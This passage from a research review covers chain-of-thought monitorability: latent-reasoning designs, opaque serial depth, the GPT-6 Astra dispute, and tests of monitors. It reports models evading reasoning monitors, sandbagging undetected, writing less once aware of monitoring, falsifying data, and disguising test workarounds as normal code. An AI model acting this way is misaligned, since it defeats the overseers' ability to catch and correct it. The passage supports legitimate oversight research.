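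On December 3, 2026, Xiong, Chen and colleagues published a version with many more connections in *Attention Latent Feedback*. Each layer can read what it and deeper layers computed at the previous token, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. In their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, while generating text took about 1% more computation. They also found that feeding back a layer somewhat below the last worked better than feeding back the last layer, perhaps because the last layer specializes in predicting a token that the next position will receive anyway.

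Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has a different kind of hidden channel. It drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 steps, usually stopping after 12 to 16. Each step passes both a readable draft and vectors to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's opaque serial depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate states count as readable. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

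Engels and colleagues argue that interpretability tools can often show what these vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that such tools can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect them to work less well as models grow. Even the drafts may be hard to follow, because the model changes text in many places at once instead of setting out an argument from beginning to end.

### Replacing the text with vectors

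Designs that write no reasoning are older than most of these hybrids. The best known is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues at Meta described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). After reading a question and a marker that opens the reasoning, the model stops choosing tokens and instead uses the last layer's vector at each position directly as the input at the next. After a set number of these steps, a second marker switches it back to text to write the answer.

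Pretraining does not prepare a model to take vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. They began with written solutions, replaced the first step with vectors, then the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. They used GPT-2, a small model. On grade-school math problems, it scored 34.1% with vectors, 42.9% with written reasoning, and 16.5% with neither. On logic puzzles that required searching through a web of relationships, it scored 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with written reasoning. Their explanation is that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one.

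One variation feeds back a blend of tokens, each weighted by its probability. Another, abstract chain of thought, adds tokens with no assigned meaning to the vocabulary and lets the model learn to reason with them. These tokens are discrete, like ordinary ones, and a monitor can log them all, but there is no dictionary for translating them.

### How much can happen without text

Opaque serial depth measures how much serial computation each design can do without writing text. A transformer with *L* layers has a depth of *L* per token. If it runs the whole stack *r* times per token, the depth is *L* × *r*. If it feeds vectors back in place of text, each vector adds another *L*. The table shows the depth of each design for a model with 100 layers.

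| Design | Longest chain without readable text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, however much it writes | *L* | 100 |
| Whole stack looped twice | *L* × 2 | 200 |
| Whole stack looped 32 times | *L* × 32 | 3,200 |
| 1,000 vectors fed back, then an answer | *L* × 1,001 | 100,100 |

A model that loops only some of its layers, like Geiping and colleagues', multiplies only that part.

To convert layers into elementary steps, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

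depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, *S* is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms again come from adding numbers in pairs. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 steps. Running the stack twice gives 17,200 steps, more than any open reasoning model reaches. Feeding back 1,000 vectors gives about 8.6 million steps.

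Making the model wider has little effect by comparison. Doubling *d* adds four steps per layer, less than 5% in this example. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling depth through loops would equal years of growth under ordinary scaling. Some efficiency gains may reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automated method to estimate the depth of a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network. The model had 11 billion active parameters and 28 layers, and its estimated depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

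These figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to use it from material that people can understand. Developers must also not have added new outputs without human meanings, or trained the model to use tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Abstract chain of thought fails this test, but garbled reasoning that arises naturally in training passes it, and so does reasoning that a developer has graded. They chose this rule so that a developer could calculate the depth before training a model. As a result, a low figure doesn't guarantee legible text, only that long chains of work have to pass through text of some kind.

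A high score can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high largely because of long sequences of very small computations, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their measure.

Hidden chains of reasoning can extend beyond a single answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if a model saves vectors to a memory, reads them later, processes them and saves the results, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the depth of hidden reasoning. The same problem arises if agents send each other vectors instead of text. Memories and messages written in text don't add to this depth.

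Hidden chains of reasoning vary in depth, which is the number of steps, and in bandwidth, which is how much information each step can pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. A vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 131,072 bits, so a model would need at least 7,400 tokens to write out that much information.

Both numbers are upper limits. Most tokens in ordinary prose are fairly predictable, so they carry much less than 17.6 bits. A network can't use every bit of a vector either, since tiny changes in its numbers make almost no difference to later layers. The real ratio could therefore be well above or below 7,400. But a vector can hold a plan that would take a paragraph to write without getting close to its limit.

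Reasoning can be low-bandwidth and still unreadable. An abstract token carries as few bits as a word, but a monitor can't interpret it unless someone learns its meaning. Sheffield and colleagues also mention an argument that a narrow channel could encourage a model to hide information in its words, though they aren't sure it is convincing. Looping adds depth without widening the channel from one token to the next, so a looped model still depends much more on its text than Coconut does.

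### What monitors can recover from the vectors

When a model reasons without text, a monitor can still look inside the network. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) tested how much a monitor can recover this way. They compared models with 1 billion parameters on math problems and commonsense questions. One model answered directly, another wrote out its steps, and two more, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the steps with a small number of vectors. SIM-CoT comes with a decoder trained to turn each vector back into the written step it replaced.

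The monitors had to detect whether a hint, such as a user saying they think the answer is 1020, had changed the model's answer. Ferreira and colleagues used only correct hints, because an answer that matched a wrong hint would usually have been enough to show that the model used it. Since some of the models hardly used the hints, the researchers first trained all of them to use hints.

Some monitors read text, either what the model had written or a translation of its vectors into words. Others were probes that read the network's activations. A probe applied at the answer performed well most consistently, whether the model had reasoned in text or in vectors. On math problems, monitors that read the written steps could match it, because a model that took its answer from the hint often wrote steps that didn't lead to that answer.

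Monitors trained on the translated vectors could also catch up on math, but not on commonsense questions, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. When tested on new sets of questions, their performance mostly held up on math but fell on commonsense. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that in their tests, monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the network than on whether the model reasoned in words.

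This result is encouraging for probes, but it is weak evidence that they would detect hidden plans. The researchers trained the probes on examples they could label by running each question with and without the hint. Developers have no comparable way to collect labeled examples of a model secretly planning sabotage. The commonsense test may also have involved little latent reasoning, since the model that answered directly scored highest on it, at 68.3%.

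A probe also detects only what someone trained it to detect. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned from the agents' reasoning that the agents were trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Nobody would have trained a probe to detect that in advance. Translating the vectors into text might reveal such surprises, but the translation's accuracy depends on the decoder, and the model doesn't depend on the translation the way it depends on its own written steps.

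### Why leading models still reason in words

Leading models still reason in words, even though vectors can carry much more information, partly because latent reasoning hasn't clearly worked better. On the math problems in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, before the training on hints, CODI scored 55.5% and SIM-CoT 56.1%, compared with 61.9% for the model that wrote out its steps. The other reason is that latent reasoning is hard to train.

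A transformer learns efficiently from existing text because it already has all the tokens. It can process thousands of positions at once, since no layer needs a result from a higher layer at an earlier position. Feeding vectors back removes this advantage because each position then needs the final vector from the position before it. A text of 4,000 tokens would take 4,000 sequential passes. WeChat AI, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, likewise writes that earlier latent designs often suffered from sequential computation or needed too much memory.

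Wang and colleagues avoid most of the slowdown with an approximation. They first run the ordinary network on all positions at once. In a second pass, each position receives the first-pass vector from the position to its left, and all positions again run together. A third pass uses the vectors from the second. After *k* passes, information can travel up to *k* − 1 tokens through the hidden channel, which turns out to be enough even when *k* is only 3.

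A model trained on 75% one-pass and 25% two-pass batches worked at first but became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training. Changing the mix to 75% one-pass, 22% two-pass and 3% three-pass batches fixed this, and a similar model stayed stable through 1,000 passes. This mix averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 passes per batch, so the hidden channel adds roughly 28% to the number of passes in training. Wang and colleagues don't know why three passes are enough, and some attempts to make the schedule use less compute failed.

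Looped models keep the parallel training, but every loop adds layers to run and to train through. Nanbeige's developers settled on two loops because more loops brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. According to Raschka, training from scratch also worked better than converting an existing transformer. That makes the design harder to try on a model that a company has already paid to train.

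The evidence that looped transformers are more efficient is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that studies have found them matching ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka is more cautious in his account of Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design. At equal training compute, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped design caught up and often did better in larger models, especially on small training budgets. On the largest budget, several results were very close.

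These obstacles have been shrinking. *Attention Latent Feedback* needs only two parallel passes, and only in the last quarter of pretraining. It also lists Inkling 2 Mini, a recent model from Thinking Machines Lab that loops its middle layers three times per token. The published feedback models are still tiny compared with leading models, and methods that help small models often fail to help large ones. But if a developer finds that one of these methods works at scale, the savings will be tempting. Kahn mentions another attraction, that rivals can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears as text.

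### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* disclosed that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, called the technique "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had recently relied on written reasoning to find out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

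Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several OpenAI researchers complained that The Information had caused undue alarm. They said the company had limited its use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay readable.

If Pachocki's statement is accurate, it rules out the worst possibility, a model that feeds back many vectors in a row. Feeding back even ten would give a model about eleven times the depth of an ordinary one with the same number of layers. Astra could still use a few loops, though the statement doesn't confirm that it uses any. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses looping but notes that the statement could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The difference isn't very important for monitoring, because a 60-layer stack that runs twice is about as deep as a 120-layer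 stack that runs once.

A looped model can write a full chain of thought, and Astra does. Some of the coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. Kahn, for example, wrote that a looped model's only output in natural language is the final answer, but that describes Coconut.

The comparison with GPT-4 is less reassuring than it sounds, however. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of layers. Astra's immediate predecessors may also have been only as deep as GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, so Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Astra's reasoning was in fact harder to monitor than theirs. Pachocki attributes the wider decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture, while Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant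 factor.

Several of the experts Kahn quotes or describes worried less about Astra than about what might follow it. Once one leading company uses loops, others may copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that this could happen even if OpenAI went no further. Loops make going further easier than before, because a developer may be able to increase the number of loops in a finished model. Geiping and colleagues ran their model with twice the average number of loops used in training.

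How far this can go depends on whether more loops keep helping. Nanbeige's experience suggests that the gains fall off after two loops, in which case looped models may stay close to ordinary ones in depth. But that result comes from a model with 3 billion parameters, and leading developers don't publish comparable tests. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Pachocki promised to share more about Astra's architecture later, but in November Sheffield and colleagues still had only press reports and his one-sentence comparison to go on.

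## How quickly readability is being lost, and what causes the loss

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's layers was largely about how looping might affect written reasoning in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, shows that Astra's chain of thought was already substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. OpenAI was still looking for the reasons when it released Astra in September.

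### What a model can do without writing

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do without writing any reasoning, and it indicates how hard a task has to be before the model must write its reasoning down. As this capability grows, a model can carry out more complicated misbehavior while leaving a monitor only its actions to examine.

Researchers express no-CoT capability as a time horizon. They make the model immediately answer problems for which they know roughly how long people take, then find the human solving time at which the model succeeds half the time. Before Astra's release, UK AISI used mathematics competition problems to estimate time horizons of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. OpenAI included these estimates in the system card.

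A model can solve some problems that are longer than its horizon. Suppose that doubling the length of a problem halves the odds that a model solves it. A model with Sol's horizon would then solve 42% of five-minute problems and 6% of hour-long ones, while a model with Astra's horizon would solve 86% and 34%. So a monitor can't assume that a model wrote down its reasoning just because the task was somewhat longer than its horizon.

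Earlier OpenAI models had also improved over time, but Astra is well above their trend. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between one flagship and the next is a little more than three doublings.

UK AISI warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate, since Astra could have seen some of the problems in training and recalled the answers instead of working them out. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could do far more tasks without reasoning than earlier models could. These included tasks that require an immediate number, where it couldn't have moved its working into a tool call or the text of its answer. The tests support the direction of the change but don't establish its size. Outsiders can't easily check the size either, because OpenAI doesn't plan to let customers run Astra with its reasoning turned off.

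Half an hour of sabotage also differs from half an hour of competition math because an agent has to look at files, try things and respond to what happens. It can do this without a chain of thought by working through a long task in short steps, since the text of each command and its output is fed back into the model as input. The log then records every step but no stated reasons for them.

### How Astra's reasoning compares with Sol's

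OpenAI ran its usual monitorability tests on Astra, with Sol as the monitor. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less and leaving out or weakening the evidence a monitor needs. Astra's chain of thought was also empty or nearly empty more often. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, Astra scored lower on almost every test.

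In two tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when it reasoned at length, so length didn't explain the difference. One test involved destructive actions, and the other asked whether a patient's stated opinion had influenced an answer about health. The researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Bürger and colleagues found a similar omission in medical diagnosis, and these tests found it in a leading model.

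On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described a workaround as normal code organization, while Sol stated more plainly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this change is consistent with more motivated reasoning, but doesn't regard it as proof of deliberate concealment. UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally still follow it, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning.

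Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the hint it had used. The gains elsewhere were less reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra was just worse at hiding them. Monitors that saw everything, including the reasoning, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, so Astra's clearer actions didn't make up for its less readable reasoning.

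### Control over the chain of thought

The larger change was in CoT controllability, which OpenAI measures by giving a model instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. In March 2026, no frontier model that OpenAI tested had followed more than 15.4% of such instructions. Astra did far better six months later:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
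| Instructions followed, at 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Instructions followed (UK AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon (UK AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI compares models at equal lengths because a constraint is harder to follow throughout a long text. UK AISI likewise found that control declines considerably over longer reasoning. Since Astra also tends to write less, the difference in ordinary use is probably larger than in the first row.

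Two of OpenAI's examples show this control. When told to alternate capital and lowercase letters, Astra worked through a physics problem that way and got it right. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on how to follow the instruction, and Sol mostly avoided letters by writing symbols. In the other example, the models had to answer a history question without thinking about it. The two older models named the answer in their reasoning anyway. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly. The question required only recall, so Astra didn't need its chain of thought and could write anything there.

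That example also shows why it matters that both abilities rose together. A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought, but can do little reasoning without one, would have to use most of its text for the work itself. Being able to do more of that work without writing it down gives a model more freedom over what it writes.

### What Astra could hide, and from which monitors

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could evade monitors, mostly by instructing it to do so. The overall findings depend heavily on what the monitor could see:

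| Test | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol did | Astra almost never evaded a monitor built for this test |
| Escape from a restricted environment | Astra evaded it, mainly when reasoning little | Astra never evaded it |
| Attack on a planted target | Caught fewer attacks once Astra knew of the monitor | Caught every attack |
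| Deliberate failure on a test of dangerous knowledge | Caught under 11% of cases, against nearly 100% for Sol | The first layer of OpenAI's production system caught almost none, for either model |

Monitors that see actions still work well when the action itself is incriminating. An agent that disables a monitoring process or attacks a server leaves evidence even if it doesn't explain itself. Sandbagging leaves much less evidence, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

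Even for sabotage, a company needs a monitor that works in daily use. Many false alarms were acceptable for the specialized monitor in the first row. OpenAI's production system has to identify which cases are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes avoided getting the highest priority rating.

Astra failed to evade monitoring when it had to solve a math problem while appearing to work only on a coding task. The problem was too hard to solve without writing out the reasoning, and a monitor with full access always noticed the hidden work. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't do steganography, which means hiding reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehavior that doesn't require a chain of thought.

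This inference is weaker for tasks where the hard part is harmless, because an agent can write that part out and leave a short, harmful decision unwritten. For example, a full account of how a company's servers work is useful for both maintaining and sabotaging them.

Most of these results show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. The attack on the planted target is the exception. The researchers told Astra to carry out the attack, because it rarely did so by itself. In one version they also mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but didn't tell it to evade the monitor. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks it wrote none. OpenAI says knowing about monitoring wasn't enough to make Sol try to evade it.

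OpenAI released Astra on the grounds that it was better aligned than Sol. In one simulated research task, Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates of misbehavior aren't substantial evidence either way. Researchers used to have more written reasoning to help them judge whether a model's good behavior was sincere than they have with Astra.

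### What the lifecycle study measured

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It used two proxies for monitorability: how capable a model is without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability), and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains (CoT controllability). Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

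The proxies avoid some problems with direct tests, whose scores depend on the choice of monitor and on having enough misbehavior to detect. A model might also manipulate its score on a direct test. Astra's score fell when OpenAI told it to make its hacks less visible to a monitor. A model could also do badly on purpose in a no-CoT test, but it can't pretend to solve a problem that it can't solve. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that the model has the ability, unless contamination explains the result.

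But both proxies measure what a model can do, and monitorability also depends on what it usually does. A model with a 30-minute horizon may still write out most of its reasoning. A high controllability score doesn't show that a model will conceal anything, or that it can conceal the reasoning it depends on.

Low scores are also only partly reassuring. Neither proxy would detect omissions like those in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, or a gradual drift into shorthand. Neither accounts for what a monitor could learn from actions. So the study can show which changes raise the two proxy scores, but not how much of Astra's lost monitorability came from each change.

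### Better pretraining

The standard measure of pretraining is perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1/64, or 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in predicting tokens is key to understanding advances in AI, and proposes perplexity as a metric developers could use in shared safety standards.

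Lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, plausibly because human text often skips steps. A textbook may give a problem and then its answer, or move from one equation to another that follows only after some algebra. To predict the next token well, the network has to work out the missing steps in its layers. A model that predicts such text better has probably learned to do more reasoning in each forward pass, which it can do without more layers by making better use of the ones it has.

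The evidence for the link is fairly strong. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects results showing that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can later do without a chain of thought, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation across successive models can't isolate the cause, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. But OpenAI's 2025 finding that larger models were generally harder to monitor also supports the link.

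Better pretraining could also explain the timing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, including the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve with GPT-5.3, with a huge gain by GPT-6.2 and a further one in an unreleased model.

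If those figures are right, conditions for monitoring were unusually good until late 2025. Models became more capable mainly by learning to reason in text, while the amount of reasoning they could do in one forward pass, without writing it down, probably grew more slowly. Once pretraining improved again, this unwritten reasoning began to catch up.

The figures have weaknesses. Perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens and on which text the developer uses for the test, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set was small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the long flat stretch may be partly an artifact of measurement.

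Lower perplexity would be the hardest of the proposed causes to remove, because lowering it is the purpose of pretraining. A developer can't avoid the effect on monitoring without giving up some of the capability it is trying to gain.

### Reinforcement learning and model-generated data

In OpenAI's March study, controllability fell during a small open model's reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it rose during Astra's. OpenAI says that previous models had not shown this increase and that it was investigating the cause.

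The two results can both be right. Mathematics problems give a model no practice in following instructions about how it reasons. But a leading model trains on a much wider range of tasks, and developers supervise many of its messages to people and other AIs. Learning to keep those messages in a required form may also make the model better at controlling the form of its reasoning. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra, but it would explain why training on mathematics alone had the opposite effect.

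Training on model-generated data could have a similar effect. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which include many examples of a model doing exactly what a prompt asked. If the older model had some control over its reasoning, the new one could start with that much control and gain more. This control could build up over several generations even if no single increase looked alarming.

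A model may also learn that its reasoning is usually monitored without being told so directly, because recent training data probably includes a great deal of published discussion about companies reading models' reasoning. This would affect what the model writes more than its ability to follow instructions, so neither proxy would measure it well.

### Architecture

In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes aren't responsible for the difference in controllability. In the lifecycle study, it says that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Both statements can be true because they concern different abilities. Extra depth lets a network do more before it writes a token, but gives it no obvious help with controllability tasks such as alternating capital letters.

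In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), Raschka examines whether looping is the cause. According to 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of the essay, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he concludes that Astra writes less just because it is a better model. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret.

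That is a good explanation for shorter reasoning, which accounts for most of the drop in Astra's scores. But it doesn't explain why Astra was harder to monitor in some tests even when it wrote as much as Sol. The explanation is also compatible with looping having some effect, since one way a model can be better is to do more computation between tokens.

Pachocki's comparison of Astra's depth with GPT-4's puts some limit on how much looping could have contributed, though draganover says architecture may have added to the effect of pretraining. Outsiders can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining without knowing how many layers Sol and Astra have.

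### Accidental pressure

Another possible cause is accidentally grading the reasoning during training, as happened with GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's reasoning faced no significant direct pressure of this kind.

The results mostly support OpenAI's position. GPT-5.4 Thinking had almost no control over its reasoning despite such grading, while Astra has a lot of control and no known exposure to it. Claude Mythos Preview had more exposure than its predecessor and modestly more control, but it was also much more capable.

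Feedback spillover from grading answers is harder to rule out. OpenAI worked hard to make Astra behave and answer more safely than Sol, and its statement covers only direct grading. Spillover would probably remove awkward admissions first. The gap that remained after OpenAI matched the two models for length resembles this, because Astra gave respectable reasons for answers that something else had influenced. But better pretraining could produce the same result if the model no longer needs to think about the influence in words, and OpenAI hasn't published a test that distinguishes between the two explanations.

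### Whether capability alone explains the drop

In September OpenAI said that it didn't attribute Astra's increased control to architecture or direct grading, and that the increase correlated with the model's no-CoT capability. Greater intelligence is therefore the natural explanation. It is also the most worrying, because it would make every developer's stronger models harder to monitor. If particular training choices are responsible instead, a developer may be able to reverse them.

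There are three reasons to doubt that capability is the whole explanation. First, Astra's no-CoT horizon rose much faster than earlier progress suggested, although contamination may account for part of that. Second, the effect of reinforcement learning on controllability reversed, which more of the same training shouldn't cause. Third, solving harder physics problems doesn't require the ability to follow arbitrary rules about capital letters at the same time.

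Another result doesn't fit well with the idea that Astra simply became better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI could make Astra less monitorable by telling it to be, but couldn't make it more monitorable the same way. Better control should have let Astra put more evidence in its reasoning as well as leave more out.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer in the lifecycle study. The study links unwritten reasoning directly to lower perplexity, a specific measure of capability that is close to what Pachocki means by intelligence. It also finds separate effects from architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which supports part of the critics' case. OpenAI still expects the overall trend to continue as models improve.

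On this evidence, the two warning signs probably have different causes. No-CoT capability has grown mostly because of better pretraining, and perhaps partly because of architecture, and developers are unlikely to give up those gains. The sudden rise in control looks more like a result of how OpenAI trained this particular model, and OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can undo the rise in future training runs.

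### Faster than the forecast

For *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities. They forecast that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless people intervened effectively. In a personal summary of the report, Taylor described current oversight as "Not great, not terrible" and wrote that AIs that deliberately did bad things could usually be caught. Taylor also thought that oversight might be relatively easy for now, and expected growing capability to be the main problem.

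When UK AISI's findings on Astra came out in September, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, cautioned that it was too early to tell whether they represented a trend. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Tomek Korbak, who was then at OpenAI and had co-led the 2025 position paper, was "deeply worried" and said chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

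By December the institute had an answer to Narayan's question. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties they had tracked in tests of frontier models since the May forecast were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". They had predicted the direction correctly but underestimated the speed of some changes, even though the forecast looked less than a year ahead. They had also consulted experts inside the AI companies, so other people's estimates of the timing probably need wide margins of error too.

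Monitors can still work when a model's reasoning becomes less readable. UK AISI tested Astra for abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether it could actually do so. The institute also had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. In OpenAI's tests, full-access monitors still caught nearly all sabotage. Those results are the better guide to how much protection remains, but they come from the company that sells the model.

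Readable reasoning had also arrived quickly. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 OpenAI first saw results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The company released o1 about 15 months later, and DeepSeek's recipe let others copy the method within another four months. Safety researchers took longer to learn how to use the reasoning text. OpenAI published its broad set of monitorability tests only in December 2025, when most leading reasoning models still did fairly well on them.

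Astra came out two years after o1 and nine months after those tests. Researchers had a standard measure of monitorability for less than a year before a flagship model did substantially worse on it. Some of the lost monitorability may return if OpenAI can reverse the rise in control, and Astra's longer chains of thought are still mostly informative.

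## Keeping reasoning readable and finding substitutes

Developers can try to protect the readability that remains by keeping graders from seeing the reasoning, testing a model's monitorability before release, limiting how much it can compute without writing, and training it to reason more openly. If readability declines anyway, they will need other ways to find out what a model is doing.

### Protecting what the model already writes

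Anthropic and OpenAI have both graded their models' reasoning by accident, although leaving it ungraded seems like the easiest measure, because the developer only has to keep the reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI has since built a system that detects such errors automatically, and Redwood Research's reviewer hopes it will prevent more of them.

That system can't prevent feedback spillover, where grading the answer changes the reasoning that led to it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces two mitigations, one for each way this happens. It reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another. In principle, a developer can weaken spillover by separating the reasoning from the answer in training, for example by applying the penalty for a bad answer only to the answer's tokens, so that it doesn't directly discourage the candid reasoning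 before them.

Korbak says that measuring monitorability and using the results in training and release decisions is one of the few interventions in this area without a significant downside. But OpenAI measured the decline in Astra's monitorability and released the model anyway. Measurement is more likely to change a decision if the developer sets a minimum acceptable score beforehand.

A developer can calculate opaque serial depth before training begins, so it can reject a design before paying to train it. But the measure misses some changes. Sheffield and colleagues note that if agents already do a lot of hidden computation, depth won't reflect a switch from sending each other text to sending vectors. A low depth also doesn't make a model write anything useful, which is the aim of the fourth measure.

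### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Training for readability seems to conflict with the rule against grading the reasoning. If a developer rewards text that a monitor rates as clear, the model may learn to satisfy that monitor, much as penalizing bad thoughts taught a model to hide them. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker, Louizos and Krueger avoid this by training without a monitor and instead rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows it.

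Their measure is mutual information. For a prompt *X*, a chain of thought *Z* and an output *O*, it is:

I(O; Z | X) = average of log [ p(O | X, Z) ÷ p(O | X) ]

The denominator, p(O | X), is how likely the output seems to someone who has seen only the prompt. The numerator is how likely it seems to someone who has also read the chain of thought. If the chain of thought adds no information about the output, the two are equal and the logarithm is 0.

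Nobody can calculate p(O | X) exactly, because that would mean averaging over every chain of thought the model might have written. The researchers use the ones it did write. As in DeepSeek's method, the model makes *n* attempts at each prompt. Attempt *i* then earns this reward:

rᵢ = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log ( (1/n) × Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here π is the probability that the model itself gives to an output, and the sum runs over all *n* chains of thought.

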